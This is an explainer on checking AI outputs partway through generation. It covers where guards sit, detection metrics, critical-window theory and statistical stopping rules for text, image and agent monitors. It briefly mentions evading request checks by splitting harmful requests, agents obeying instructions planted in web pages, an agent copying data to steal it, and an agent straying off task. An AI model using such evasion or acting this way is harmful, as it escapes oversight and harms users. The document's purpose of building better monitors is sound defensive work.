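# Stopping or steering AI outputs before they are complete

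## Checking before, during and after generation

Generative AI systems build their outputs step by step. A language model adds text one small piece at a time, an image model turns random noise into a picture through repeated corrections, and an AI agent takes an action, receives the result and takes the next action. An operator can therefore choose when to check for harmful material. Most moderation systems use a *completed-output check*, a safety judgment made only once the whole output exists. An operator can also check the *prefix*, the part of the output produced so far, and end or correct the output before the harmful part appears. However, a prefix is only partial evidence of what would have followed.

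### How text, images and agent runs come about

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a request, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats the computation on the longer text. Each token depends on the request and on the tokens before it, so the 400th token does not exist until the model has produced the first 399. Most chat products stream the text, displaying tokens as the model produces them. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer*, a guide to the chip maker's moderation software, attributes the commercial appeal of streaming to a shorter wait for the first token, even though the pace of later tokens hardly changes.

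Diffusion models, the most common kind of image generator, work differently. During training, developers add noise to clean images until nothing recognisable remains, and a neural network learns to reverse the process. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field, compares the noising to a sugar cube dissolving in tea. Hugging Face's *Quickstart*, the introduction to a widely used software library, describes how the trained model generates a picture. A text encoder converts the user's request into numbers that guide the network. The network starts from random noise in a compressed representation and predicts what to remove at each denoising step. After a set number of steps, a decoder converts the result into pixels. A safety check that needs an ordinary picture partway through must therefore decode the unfinished result early.

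Early diffusion models needed a thousand steps or more. Fifty is now common but far from universal. In *Haste Makes Waste?*, Ziv and Sharif (2026) used the default of 50 steps for FLUX Dev and 28 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. They used only four for "distilled" models, which developers train to imitate a slower model in one to four steps. A rule such as "check after step 15" cannot work for a model that finishes in four. Ziv and Sharif also found that these fast models often produce unsafe images more readily than the slow ones they imitate. Some image generators do not use diffusion. OpenAI's first DALL-E produced a grid of 1,024 image tokens one at a time, much as a language model produces text.

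An agent is a language model with access to tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account. The model produces a tool call, ordinary software executes it, and the result comes back as an observation that the model takes into account in its next call. The sequence of actions and observations is the agent's *trajectory*. A half-written answer or half-formed image harms nobody if it never leaves the server, but the prefix of a trajectory may already include deleting files or sending an email. Checking only the complete trajectory is therefore often too late to prevent harm.

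### Where a check can sit

Checking the request takes the least time and computation. The check has only the user's words to go on, but it runs before the model starts the heavier computation of generating an answer. *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system in which the request check adds a median of 11 to 15 milliseconds, while the check on the finished answer adds 0.9 to 1.2 seconds. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared a range of guardrails, which are separate programs that monitor what goes into and comes out of a model. Most request checks added almost no delay, and some made the average response faster because the model doesn't have to answer blocked requests. An attacker can get past a request check by disguising a harmful request, for example by splitting it into pieces that each look innocent.

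A check on the completed output has the most evidence to use, since it covers both the request and the whole answer. Even so, in a comparison by Wang and colleagues, it stopped only about as many attacks as a check on the request alone. They tested three guards in both positions around Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and averaged the results over nine kinds of attack. Without a guard, 23.7% of attacks succeeded. With Llama Guard, 22.7% succeeded when it checked requests and 22.5% when it checked answers. The figures were 14.3% and 15.8% for WildGuard, and 13.5% and 14.1% for GuardReasoner. On harmless requests that merely sound toxic, all three guards raised fewer false alarms when they checked the answer, probably because a harmless answer clears up an ambiguous request. The model already refused most attacks without a guard, which left less room for a guard in either position to help.

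Checking the complete output also involves the longest wait and the most computation. The guard itself can add little delay. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) cites 4 to 1,430 milliseconds a turn for different guard models. But the guard cannot start until the generator has finished, and by then the entire output has been computed. For image generation, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, built a detector that takes readings at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50 and decides once, after step 15. When it raises an alarm, the remaining 35 steps never run, which cuts the time spent on that image by more than 60%.

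A check on the prefix uses the request and the output so far. If the operator runs the model itself, the check can also use the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes while producing each token or denoising step. The check may have to run hundreds of times for one answer, and the computing resources this takes depend on the design. According to *PGuard* (2026), serving a second large guard model beside the main one raises the total to as much as 2.7 times that of the main model alone. PGuard, which reuses the main model's computation, adds 3.6% for text and 1.9% for inputs that include images.

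For agents, the natural time to run a check is just before each tool call. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that inspecting every call on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using agents, took about 600 milliseconds per call. With an average of 4.22 calls per task, the inspections took 2.53 seconds per task, or 7.24% of the time the tasks took. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers of agents, warns that when several agents work in a chain, its request checks run only for the first agent and its output checks only for the agent that produces the final answer, so a dangerous tool call in the middle of the chain passes both. The guide advises putting the check next to the tool that has the side effect.

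### A twenty-second answer

A model that produces 50 tokens a second takes 20 seconds to write a 1,000-token answer. An operator who checks only completed outputs can hold the text back until the check is done, as NVIDIA's software does by default. Every reader then looks at an empty screen for 20 seconds plus the time of the check, including the great majority whose answers are harmless. The operator can instead stream the text and judge it afterwards. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, call the interval between showing the text and judging it an "exposure window".

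If harmful content first appears at token 300 (the *onset*), the reader reaches it after 6 seconds. A completed-output check cannot flag it until second 20, when the remaining 700 tokens are already on the screen. *Streaming moderation* scores the answer while the model is producing it and can stop it partway. If it stops the answer at token 320, the reader has seen about 20 tokens of the harmful passage, and the operator avoids computing the remaining 680. Stopping at token 280 would prevent all exposure, but the text up to that point contains nothing harmful, so the check would have to rely on a prediction. If the prediction is wrong, a reader with a legitimate question loses the last 720 tokens of the answer.

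An operator can compromise by displaying the text one second late, which gives the check a 50-token lead over the display. Commercial tools offer similar settings that release text in chunks. NVIDIA warns its customers that without such a buffer, objectionable text may already have reached the user by the time the check flags it.

### What a system can do after an alarm

The simplest response to a violation detected partway through an answer is to end the answer there. *Handle streaming refusals*, Anthropic's guide for developers, explains that a classifier on the company's API does this and labels the ending a refusal. This differs from the model declining in ordinary prose and from the API rejecting a request before any answer begins.

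A system can also pause for human approval. In OpenAI's design, the software records a sensitive tool call without executing it and saves the state of the run. A person then approves or rejects the call, possibly much later, and the same run continues. This works well for agents, where a few actions in a long run pose most of the risk, but poorly for chat answers, where a person would have to approve each sentence.

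*Steering* changes the course of generation while letting it continue. Some image systems adjust the guidance at each denoising step to move the picture away from nudity or violence, and the user still gets an image. The detector by Li, Wu and colleagues instead stops generating the images it flags and leaves the others unchanged.

A system can undo and retry by discarding the latest part of the output and generating again from an earlier point, perhaps with a different model. If nobody has seen the text yet, the only drawback is the extra computation. With an agent, this works only if the action is reversible, and retrying can itself do damage. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) traces nearly all the harm from its interventions to the first two steps of runs that would have succeeded without them.

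Last, an operator can remove text from the screen after displaying it. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, describe this as the usual consequence of displaying text before checking the completed output. The reader may have read or copied the text by then.

A detector can be accurate enough to trigger a pause but not a stop, because an unnecessary pause takes a minute of somebody's time, while an unnecessary stop may throw away an hour of an agent's work.

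### Already harmful, going to be harmful, or meant to harm

Much of the confusion about early checks comes from mixing up three questions: whether the prefix is already harmful, whether the complete output will be, and whether somebody intends harm. Kavumba and colleagues give the example of the prefix "To build a bomb, first you must". It contains no instructions yet, so a detector for the onset of harmful content can correctly classify it as safe. But most continuations are harmful, so its *future risk*, the expected harmfulness of the complete output given the request and the prefix, is high.

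Judging whether a partial answer is already harmful and predicting whether it will become harmful require different training labels. A developer who labels every prefix of a harmful answer as harmful teaches the detector that openings such as "I" and "The" are dangerous. A high predicted risk also doesn't mean that the answer being generated will be harmful. If seven in ten continuations of a prefix are harmful, a check that stops generation there also blocks the three that are harmless, perhaps because the model changes course and declines.

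Whether a request has harmful intent is a separate question from whether the answer is harmful. Li, Sheng and colleagues built a dataset of some 29,000 requests paired with answers. Of the 18,768 requests with harmful intent, 6,091 received a harmless answer, while 160 requests without such intent received a harmful one. A check that infers harmful output from harmful intent would wrongly flag those 6,091 answers. The dataset was assembled for training, so these are not the rates that a deployed product would see. With agents, the link between intent and harm is weaker still. An agent can delete the wrong folder while trying to be useful, or follow an instruction that a stranger planted in a web page and that the user never saw.

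The image detector by Li, Wu and colleagues works on half-formed images, but its developers score it on whether it detects unsafe requests, even if the finished image would have been harmless. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how often the detector would allow a harmless image that came from a suspicious prompt.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Take a made-up test with 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful.

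| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

*Recall*, or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful cases that the check flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags (45 of 900, or 5%). *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are harmful (80 of 125, or 64%). *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Here it is 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or about 0.71.

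F1 depends heavily on how common harmful outputs are in the test. If the check keeps its recall of 80% and false positive rate of 5%, but only 100 of 100,000 outputs are harmful, it flags 80 harmful outputs and 4,995 harmless ones. Precision drops below 2% and F1 to about 0.03. Many benchmarks contain a far higher share of harmful material than ordinary traffic does, so an operator cannot tell from a high F1 on one of them how many innocent users a check would interrupt.

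Most detectors produce a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which a score triggers an alarm. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. *AUROC*, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A detector with a good AUROC can still have poor recall at the low false positive rates that a product needs. Li, Wu and colleagues therefore report mainly the recall at a false positive rate of 5%, which in their test allowed at most 15 false alarms on 300 harmless prompts.

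None of these measures accounts for when the alarm comes. An alarm on the last token of a harmful answer counts as a hit in the table, even if the reader has already seen everything before it. Kavumba and colleagues therefore sort harmful answers by whether the check caught them on time, caught them late or missed them. An alarm is on time if it comes no later than the end of the sentence in which the harm begins.

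## When an unfinished output settles what the finished one will be

The prefix limits how accurately any detector can forecast the finished output, and the limit depends on how much of that output the prefix has already fixed. Much the same mathematics describes this limit for text, images and agent runs, because chance usually plays some part in how each continues.

### Risk as an average over continuations

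Imagine freezing an answer at token 100 and letting the model finish it 1,000 times. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so the endings differ. A judge, human or automated, gives each complete answer a harm score between 0 and 1. The average of the 1,000 scores is an estimate of the future risk at token 100. Kavumba and colleagues define the exact quantity as an expectation:

V(x, y) = E[ O(x, y + z) ], where z is drawn from q(z | x, y)

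Here x is the request, y is the prefix, z is a continuation, O is the judge's score for the complete output, and q is the probability of each continuation. If the judge only answers yes or no, V is the probability that the complete output will be harmful.

The risk of a prefix is defined only relative to q. For the prefix "To get into a locked car, start by", the risk is low if the model writing the rest nearly always goes on to recommend a locksmith. The risk is much higher if someone has removed the model's safety training. For an agent, q also has to cover what the tools return, so editing a web page that the agent is about to read can change the risk even if the trajectory so far is the same.

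The choice of q, the model that supplies the sampled continuations, measurably affects how well a detector works. Kavumba and colleagues train their detector, StreamGuard, on the scores of such continuations, and in one comparison they changed only q. The detector stopped 93.8% of harmful answers on time when the continuations came from Llama 3 8B, and 85.9% when they came from Qwen2.5 7B. The false positive rates on harmless answers were 5.2% and 4.4%, respectively, a gap no larger than the variation between training runs. An operator who attaches such a detector to a model other than q gets forecasts based on how q tends to continue an answer.

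If q matches the model's real behaviour, the current risk equals the average of the risks after the next token, weighted by how likely each token is. So if some next tokens raise the risk, others must lower it. A detector whose score gradually rises in nearly every answer is faulty, because a correct forecast cannot drift in a predictable direction.

### How far one sentence moves the odds

Suppose that 2% of a model's answers to a certain kind of request are harmful. Of the harmful answers, 90% open agreeably ("Sure, here's how"), but so do 30% of the harmless ones. Among 10,000 answers, 200 are harmful and 9,800 harmless. The agreeable opening appears in 180 of the harmful answers and 2,940 of the harmless ones, so an answer that opens this way has a 180 in 3,120 chance of being harmful, or about 6%. If the answer opens in some other way, the chance falls to 0.3%.

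Bayes' rule gives the same result more quickly in odds form. The odds of harm start at 2 to 98. An agreeable opening is three times as likely in a harmful answer as in a harmless one, so the odds become 6 to 98. Suppose a later sentence is 200 times as likely in harmful answers with that opening as in harmless answers with it. The odds become 1,200 to 98, and the risk of harm is about 92%.

The ratio of 200 could arise if the sentence appears in 80% of the harmful answers with this opening and 0.4% of the harmless ones. Stopping at the opening catches 180 harmful answers and cuts off 2,940 harmless ones, while waiting for the sentence catches 144 and cuts off about 12. But a sentence that separates the two groups so reliably may well be the first harmful instruction, in which case the alarm comes only as the harmful content begins and the forecast gives no advance warning.

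Like precision, these figures depend on how common harmful answers are. If half the answers were harmful, the agreeable opening alone would raise the risk to 75%, and a detector trained on such a mix could learn to treat friendliness as strong evidence of harm.

### Erasing the end and generating it again

Bayes' rule shows how to use evidence, but not when strong evidence becomes available during generation. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) develops a theory of this for both language models and diffusion models. The theory starts from an experiment in which one erases part of a finished output that has a known feature, has the same model regenerate the missing part, and checks whether the feature returns.

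Erasing text means deleting the last t tokens, and erasing an image means adding noise of strength t to the finished picture. The feature nearly always returns after a little erasure, but after complete erasure it returns only as often as the model would have produced it anyway. The theory requires that each further erasure depend only on what is left, which is true for both text and image models. It applies less well to agents, because deleting an action from the record doesn't undo it in the world, and a fair rerun would also require restoring the agent's surroundings.

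Suppose a model writes stories about black cats, white cats and dogs. The experiment starts from stories about black cats, the *initial* group, which is part of a larger *target* group, all cat stories. The theory compares groups by their *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Write D(A, B; t) for the distance between what remains of outputs from group A and from group B after erasing an amount t, and let ε be a small tolerance such as 0.05. Then:

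- T_start is the largest t at which D(target, everything else; t) is at least 1 − ε².
- T_end is the smallest t at which D(initial, target; t) is at most ε.

In the example, T_start is the most one can erase while still leaving it clear that the story is about a cat and not a dog. T_end is the least one must erase to make the cat's colour unrecognisable. Generation runs from everything erased to nothing erased, so it reaches T_start first, and the names follow that order.

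Theorem 2 of the paper concerns any amount of erasure between T_end and T_start. If the model regenerates black-cat stories from there, the results are almost indistinguishable from cat stories in general. Their total variation distance is at most

ε × (1 + max(1, W) / √2)

where W is the total probability of outputs outside the target group divided by that of outputs inside it. If the model writes about cats and dogs equally often, W is 1, and a tolerance of 0.05 gives a distance of at most about 0.085.

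The proof has two steps. After erasure beyond T_end, the remains of a black-cat story and of a general cat story differ by at most ε. Regenerating both in the same way cannot increase this difference, because processing adds no information about where they came from. The second step compares the full model, which can also write about dogs, with a hypothetical model that writes only about cats. The two models differ only to the extent that the full model, given the remains of a cat story, still assigns probability to a dog story. Below T_start that probability is small, and a short calculation with Bayes' rule bounds the difference by ε × max(1, W) / √2. Adding the two bounds gives the theorem.

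A *critical window* lies between two such ranges of erasure. If somewhat more than the window is erased, the model writes about a cat of either colour, but if less is erased, it writes about a black cat again. The colour is settled as generation passes through the window.

To find when harm becomes settled, let the harmful outputs be both the initial and the target group. T_end is then zero, and T_start is how much one can erase and still get harmful outputs back. If 2% of outputs are harmful, W is 49 and the bound is about 36 times the tolerance ε. At a tolerance of 0.05, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing, because total variation distance is never larger than 1. A bound below 0.04 requires a tolerance of about 0.001, which means almost no overlap between harmful and harmless prefixes. As in the Bayesian example, showing that a rare outcome is settled takes very strong evidence.

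### Two clouds and a shared opening

The simplest diffusion example has two kinds of picture, each a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud of points in a space with many dimensions. Both clouds have a spread of 1 in every direction, and their centres lie at μ and −μ. Noising for a time t shrinks the distance between the centres to 2‖μ‖e^(−t), where ‖μ‖ is the length of μ, and leaves the spread at 1. At t = ln ‖μ‖ the centres are 2 apart, and if both kinds are equally common, the best possible detector identifies the right cloud 84% of the time. That figure is 64% one unit of time closer to pure noise and 99.7% one unit closer to the finished picture.

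Li and colleagues prove that the window surrounds ln ‖μ‖ and that its width depends on the tolerance but not on the number of dimensions. Moving the clouds further apart shifts the window towards the noisy end without widening it, so large differences between pictures are settled before small ones.

For text, the example is a model with a harmful mode and a safe mode that produce the same words up to some point. The window is the next k tokens, over which the modes diverge until at most a fraction ε of harmful prefixes could also have come from the safe mode. If the safe mode always begins with a refusal, the window is at the start of the answer, but it can also come much later. In a demonstration by Anthropic, Claude broke off a coding task to look at pictures of Yellowstone. According to the theory, the window was where the agent first decided to search for them.

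Training can change the point in an output at which harm is settled. If developers fine-tune a model on answers that begin badly and then correct the mistake, a bad beginning can still lead to a safe ending. The model is safer, but its partial outputs are weaker evidence of how its answers will end. A detector that still treats a bad beginning as decisive will stop answers that would have become safe.

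### Windows in real models

The change can be abrupt in image models. In *Critical windows*, an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, Li and Chen (2024) had Stable Diffusion 2.1 generate 200 portraits of laboratory technicians. They added noise to each portrait, had the model remove it, and used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, to compare the person's apparent gender before and after. More than 80% of the portraits kept the same apparent gender after 80 of 100 noising steps, but only about half did after 84. Generation runs in the opposite direction, so apparent gender was settled at roughly steps 16 to 20 of generation.

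A similar test used 250 pictures of cars with 500 steps. The background and the size of the car mostly settled within the first 30 steps, and the colour settled more gradually between steps 30 and 50. This order agrees with the theory's prediction that coarse features come first, although CLIP can mislabel pictures and none of these features relates to safety.

A single text output can have many windows in which a choice is settled. Li and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to complete five sentences by choosing one of two words in each, such as whether a pirate or a ninja jumped across a ship. They cut the answer off at successive points and had the model regenerate the rest. The probability that the new answer would make the same choices as the original rose in jumps, at exactly the tokens where the model chose a word.

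The pattern is less clear in ordinary reasoning. Li and colleagues gave three small models 400 questions from each of seven mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. They cut each worked answer at a series of points and had the model regenerate the rest 100 times from each point. They counted a window wherever the probability of reaching the original final answer jumped by more than 50 percentage points from one cut to the next. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a minority of each model's answers had a window: 42.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, 30.2% for Phi-3 and 16.6% for Qwen 2.5.

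Answers with windows were wrong more often than those without. On MATH, their accuracy was lower by 41 percentage points for Llama, 36 for Phi-3 and 46 for Qwen. The gap doesn't show that windows cause mistakes, because a hard question can make a model both waver between answers and get the answer wrong.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, studied this more closely, token by token. At every position in an answer by GPT-3.5, they tried each token the model had given a probability of at least 5%, up to a maximum of ten. They generated 30 continuations from each alternative and tested statistically for sudden changes in the likely final answer. This took about a million tokens per answer, so they covered only about 30 questions for each of seven tasks.

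The share of answers with at least one sudden change was zero for a simple puzzle about coin flips, 7% for short stories, 27% for school mathematics and 63% for a task that involves joining the last letters of names. Where the test found no change, one outcome had mostly been highly probable from the start. In such cases the request has already settled the outcome, so watching the output for an early sign gains little over checking the request.

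Some of the changes had an obvious cause. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to identify an actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely one until token 34, where the model named Mia Sara instead. After that, almost every continuation ended in the wrong answer. But in a word problem about electricity use, the likely answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis. If a token like that can also determine whether an answer is harmful, a detector that looks for suspicious wording won't flag the point where the risk jumps.

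Bigelow and colleagues also estimated how often a model would draw a token that substantially changes the course of its answer, even if the answer they had sampled showed no sudden change. The chance of reaching the end without drawing such a token averaged 13% to 33%, depending on the task. A low risk at one point in an answer therefore doesn't rule out a harmful turn later.

### The limits of a prefix as evidence

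Total variation distance also limits how well detectors can work. It equals the largest difference any yes-or-no test can achieve between the rates at which it flags two groups. Before the window in which harm becomes settled, the prefixes of harmful outputs are within ε of prefixes in general, so a detector's flag rate for harmful outputs can exceed its overall flag rate by at most ε. If ε is 0.05, a detector that flags 5% of all outputs catches at most 10% of the harmful ones.

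This limit remains even with more training data, a larger detector, or access to the language model's internal activations. The model computes its activations from the same request and prefix, so they may make the available evidence easier to use, but they cannot contain evidence about random choices the model has yet to make. The operator has to wait for more output or find information elsewhere, such as in the user's earlier conversations.

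The limit applies only if the remaining steps involve randomness. Some diffusion samplers use none after the initial noise, so that noise and the request together determine the picture. In principle, a detector could then predict the outcome perfectly at the first step by running all the remaining steps itself, but this would take as much computation as generating the picture. Li and Chen point out that their experiment remains meaningful for such samplers because the noise they add to the finished picture is random.

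A window can span many steps. Li and colleagues model solving a mathematics problem as a walk in which each step leads towards the solution or away from it. A strong solver steps in the right direction with probability 0.5 + Δ, and a weak one with probability 0.5 − Δ. Telling them apart takes a number of steps proportional to 1/Δ², so halving Δ makes the window four times as long. Similarly, if an agent oversteps its instructions slightly at every action, there may be no single step that reveals it.

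A window also doesn't have to exist. The theorem is empty whenever T_end is larger than T_start, and nothing in general prevents that, though Li and colleagues show that the two are in the right order in particular examples. The theory also needs clearly separate groups, and Li and Chen acknowledge that it doesn't capture features that vary continuously. If a picture of an orange car is noised and regenerated, they expect red and yellow cars to appear at lower noise levels than purple ones, with no single moment at which the colour is decided. Harm often varies by degree too. A violent picture can become slightly more graphic with each denoising step, and the step at which it counts as harmful depends on the judge's threshold.

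Even a settled outcome doesn't establish intent. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that people usually have an intention and some kind of plan before they speak, whereas a language model may decide what to say as it goes along, unless it has first worked out its answer in hidden reasoning. The early tokens of an answer that later turns harmful may therefore contain no harmful plan to detect. With agents, a harmful plan may exist but not be visible in their actions. Suppose two agents each list a company's user accounts, copy the customer database and compress the copy, one for the nightly backup and the other to steal the data. A detector could predict with certainty that both will upload the file next and still be unable to distinguish the theft from the backup without information about who owns the destination server.

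## Deciding when the evidence is strong enough to stop

A detector produces a new score after each token, denoising step or action, and the operator needs a rule that turns these scores into a decision. A good rule accounts for how serious each kind of mistake is, and for how often the system checks, because every check is another chance of a false alarm.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Let p be the probability that the output will be harmful if generation continues. Let C be the cost of stopping a harmless output, and H the harm that stopping now would avert. Stopping is a mistake only if the output is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Continuing has an expected cost of p × H. Stopping is therefore better when p × H is larger than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

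p > C / (C + H)

If the harm would be nine times as bad as a wrong stop, the operator should stop when the probability of harm is above 10%. If it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Milder responses do less damage when they are mistaken, so their thresholds are lower. For example, if an agent's mistake would do damage worth ten hours of work, a stop that would waste an hour if wrong is justified when the probability of the mistake is above about 9%, and a one-minute pause is justified above about 0.2%.

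The rule needs scores that are real probabilities, meaning that one in ten of all the prefixes that score 0.1 should lead to harm. Many detectors' scores are not, so developers often try several thresholds on test data and choose the one with the lowest weighted sum of errors. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, did this for probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activations, which they trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They gave the false positive rate on ordinary requests a weight of 50 and the rate of missed attacks a weight of 5. Because these weights apply to rates and attacks are rare, a single missed attack can still count for more than a single wrong alarm. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, one missed attack would count as much as about 100 wrong alarms.

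### What another sentence is worth

An operator can usually wait for the next check before deciding, an option the rule above leaves out. Let d be the part of the harm that occurs during the wait if the output is harmful. If the next check were certain to be right, the expected harm from waiting would be p × d, and stopping at once would be better only when p > C / (C + d). With C = 1, H = 9 and d = 1, the threshold rises from 10% to 50%.

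Real checks are sometimes wrong. If the next check catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly stops 5% of harmless ones, the threshold for stopping at once is about 35%. If five of the nine units of harm occur during the wait, the threshold drops to about 15%.

Delaying the display of text can reduce d to zero. If an agent is about to delete a database, d may equal H, and the threshold returns to C / (C + H).

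### A thousand chances of a false alarm

Suppose a detector has a 0.01% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless answer at each token. If the system stops at the first flag and the checks are independent, it would wrongly stop about 9.5% of harmless answers over 1,000 checks (1 − 0.9999^1,000). To keep that figure at 0.1%, each check would need a false-alarm rate of about one in a million.

Checks on the same answer are rarely independent, because neighbouring prefixes are nearly identical. Suppose a system makes 1,000 checks per answer, each with a 0.01% false alarm rate. If the checks always agree in blocks of 50, there are only 20 separate chances of a false alarm, and the system wrongly stops 0.2% of harmless answers. If all 1,000 always agree, it wrongly stops 0.01%. Independent checks would wrongly stop about 9.5%, which is close to the worst case, because the total cannot exceed the sum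 of the individual rates, 10%, whatever the correlation. However, correlated errors are harder to filter out, because a detector that wrongly flags an answer about pesticides at one token will probably flag it again at the next.

Li, Sheng and colleagues compared running a classifier once, on the complete answer, with running it after every token. A version with 1.5 billion parameters correctly passed 98.15% of harmless answers when it checked only the complete answer, but only 79.19% when it checked after every token. For a version with 7 billion parameters, the share fell from 93.29% to 63.18%. Each extra check is another chance to flag a harmless answer by mistake, but this explains only part of the drop, because the classifiers had been trained only on complete answers.

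Length had a similar effect in the tests by Kramár and colleagues. One of their probes smoothed its scores and kept the highest value from anywhere in the request. It wrongly flagged 1.01% of short, ordinary requests. When the researchers added enough code to bring such requests to more than 900,000 tokens on average, the rate rose to 13.55%. About 14 independent short requests would have the same chance of producing at least one false flag, so the errors within a long request were far from independent, but the extra length still gave the probe many more chances to be wrong.

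### Requiring more than one flag

A simple remedy is to ignore isolated flags. Under the *delay-k* rule of Li, Sheng and colleagues, the system stops only once the detector has flagged k tokens anywhere in the answer. If the errors in the example above are independent, k = 2 reduces wrong stops from 9.5% to about 0.5%. With the researchers' streaming monitor, raising k increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 but reduced recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. Because flags add up, a very long harmless output can still reach k through scattered errors alone.

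The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of guard models, sets a stricter condition by requiring the detector to flag two tokens in a row. Because real errors cluster, wrong stops are more common than the roughly 0.001% expected if errors were independent. StreamGuard, the forecasting detector by Kavumba and colleagues, follows the same rule. Its largest version still flagged 4.5% of harmless answers in a test where those answers share much of their wording with unsafe requests. Of 813 harmful answers, it flagged 92.6% on time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%.

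Smoothing uses the size of the scores as well as the number of flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Anthropic trained on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that one outlying score counts for only a sixteenth of the average. When the probe is in use, the system blends each new score with the previous average, so it has to store only one number.

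Too much averaging hides short harmful passages. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a probe that averaged over the whole request missed 99.13% of attacks in very long inputs. Using the highest smoothed score instead reduced misses to 1.73%, but the false positive rate was 13.55%. A more elaborate probe, which weights the tokens within windows of ten and uses the highest window score, missed 3.03% and had a false positive rate of 1.23%.

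### Wald's two thresholds

Counting flags treats weak and strong evidence alike. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945, instead multiplies likelihood ratios, as in the odds form of Bayes' rule. Each ratio compares how likely an observation is in a harmful answer and in a harmless one. The test stops the answer when the product exceeds an upper threshold A, clears it when the product falls below a lower threshold B, and otherwise keeps going. If α is the acceptable false alarm rate and β the acceptable share of misses, the usual settings are

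A = (1 − β) / α and B = β / (1 − α)

*ConSol* (2025), which uses the test to save computation when sampling a model's reasoning, gives α = 0.05 and β = 0.10 as an example. These values make A 18 and B about 0.105. Suppose a detector flags 60% of sentences in harmful answers and 10% in harmless ones. Each flagged sentence then multiplies the product by 6, and each unflagged one multiplies it by about 0.44. If the first two sentences are flagged, the product reaches 36, which is above A, and the test stops the answer. If the first three are unflagged, the product falls to about 0.09, which is below B, and the test clears the answer.

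If the observations are independent and follow the same distribution throughout, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. Generated text violates both conditions. An answer can begin harmlessly and turn harmful at token 300, after the test has ended and classified it as harmless. Removing the lower threshold keeps the test running but does not fully solve the problem, because in the example, ten unflagged sentences lower the product so much that it then takes seven flagged ones in a row to reach 18.

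Wald's upper threshold also doesn't replace the cost rule. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, a product of 18 raises the probability of harm to only 1.8%. Reaching 10% takes a product of 111.

### Guarantees that allow constant checking

Some tests limit the false alarm rate no matter how often the operator checks or when the output ends. They use an *e-process*, which *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) defines as a score that starts at 1, never becomes negative and, if the hypothesis being tested is true, has an expected value of at most 1 at any stopping time. Here the hypothesis is that the output is harmless. By Ville's inequality, the probability that a harmless output's score ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To keep the false alarm rate at or below 0.1%, the operator stops the output when its score reaches 1,000.

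The reason is the same as for a gambler who starts with one pound, plays only fair games and quits on reaching 1,000 pounds. If the probability of reaching 1,000 pounds were above one in 1,000, the gambler would end with more than one pound on average, and the games would not be fair. The games can depend on one another as long as each is fair given everything that happened before it, so the guarantee still holds when checks are correlated.

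*Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) applies e-processes token by token to find watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that identify machine-written text. The designer of a watermark can know how its score behaves on unmarked text, but the designer of a harm monitor can only estimate how a harm score behaves on harmless text. An e-process built on that estimate no longer has the exact guarantee.

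Popular tests of this kind limit false alarms but don't by themselves limit misses, according to *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)* (2026), a paper on online experiments. The threshold of 1/α can also be stricter than necessary. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that an operator who commits to a maximum length can use a lower one.

A simpler method works if the operator has enough harmless examples. *Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* (2026), which concerns AI-generated video, warns against setting a separate threshold for each prefix length, because false alarms add up across the checks. It instead recommends recording the highest score each harmless example reaches and setting one threshold on those maximums. If 1% of the maximums exceed the threshold, about 1% of similar harmless outputs will trigger a false alarm, however correlated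 the checks are.

### Putting the guarantees to use

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a single threshold of this kind for generated text. Their procedure, conformal risk control, picks the most sensitive threshold for which

(a + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where n is the number of harmless calibration answers, a is how many of them trigger an alarm at any point, and ε is the target false alarm rate. With 999 answers and a target of 1%, the threshold may produce at most nine false alarms. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. A stricter version holds for all but a small, chosen share of those sets.

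The method kept false alarms within the target on two collections of harmful and harmless conversations. It caught nearly all the harmful cases when it used a detector trained for streaming, but less than 80% when it used Llama Guard on conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model. The guarantee covers false alarms, so a weak detector can still miss many harmful cases. The method can limit misses instead, but in a test on mathematics problems this led to many false alarms.

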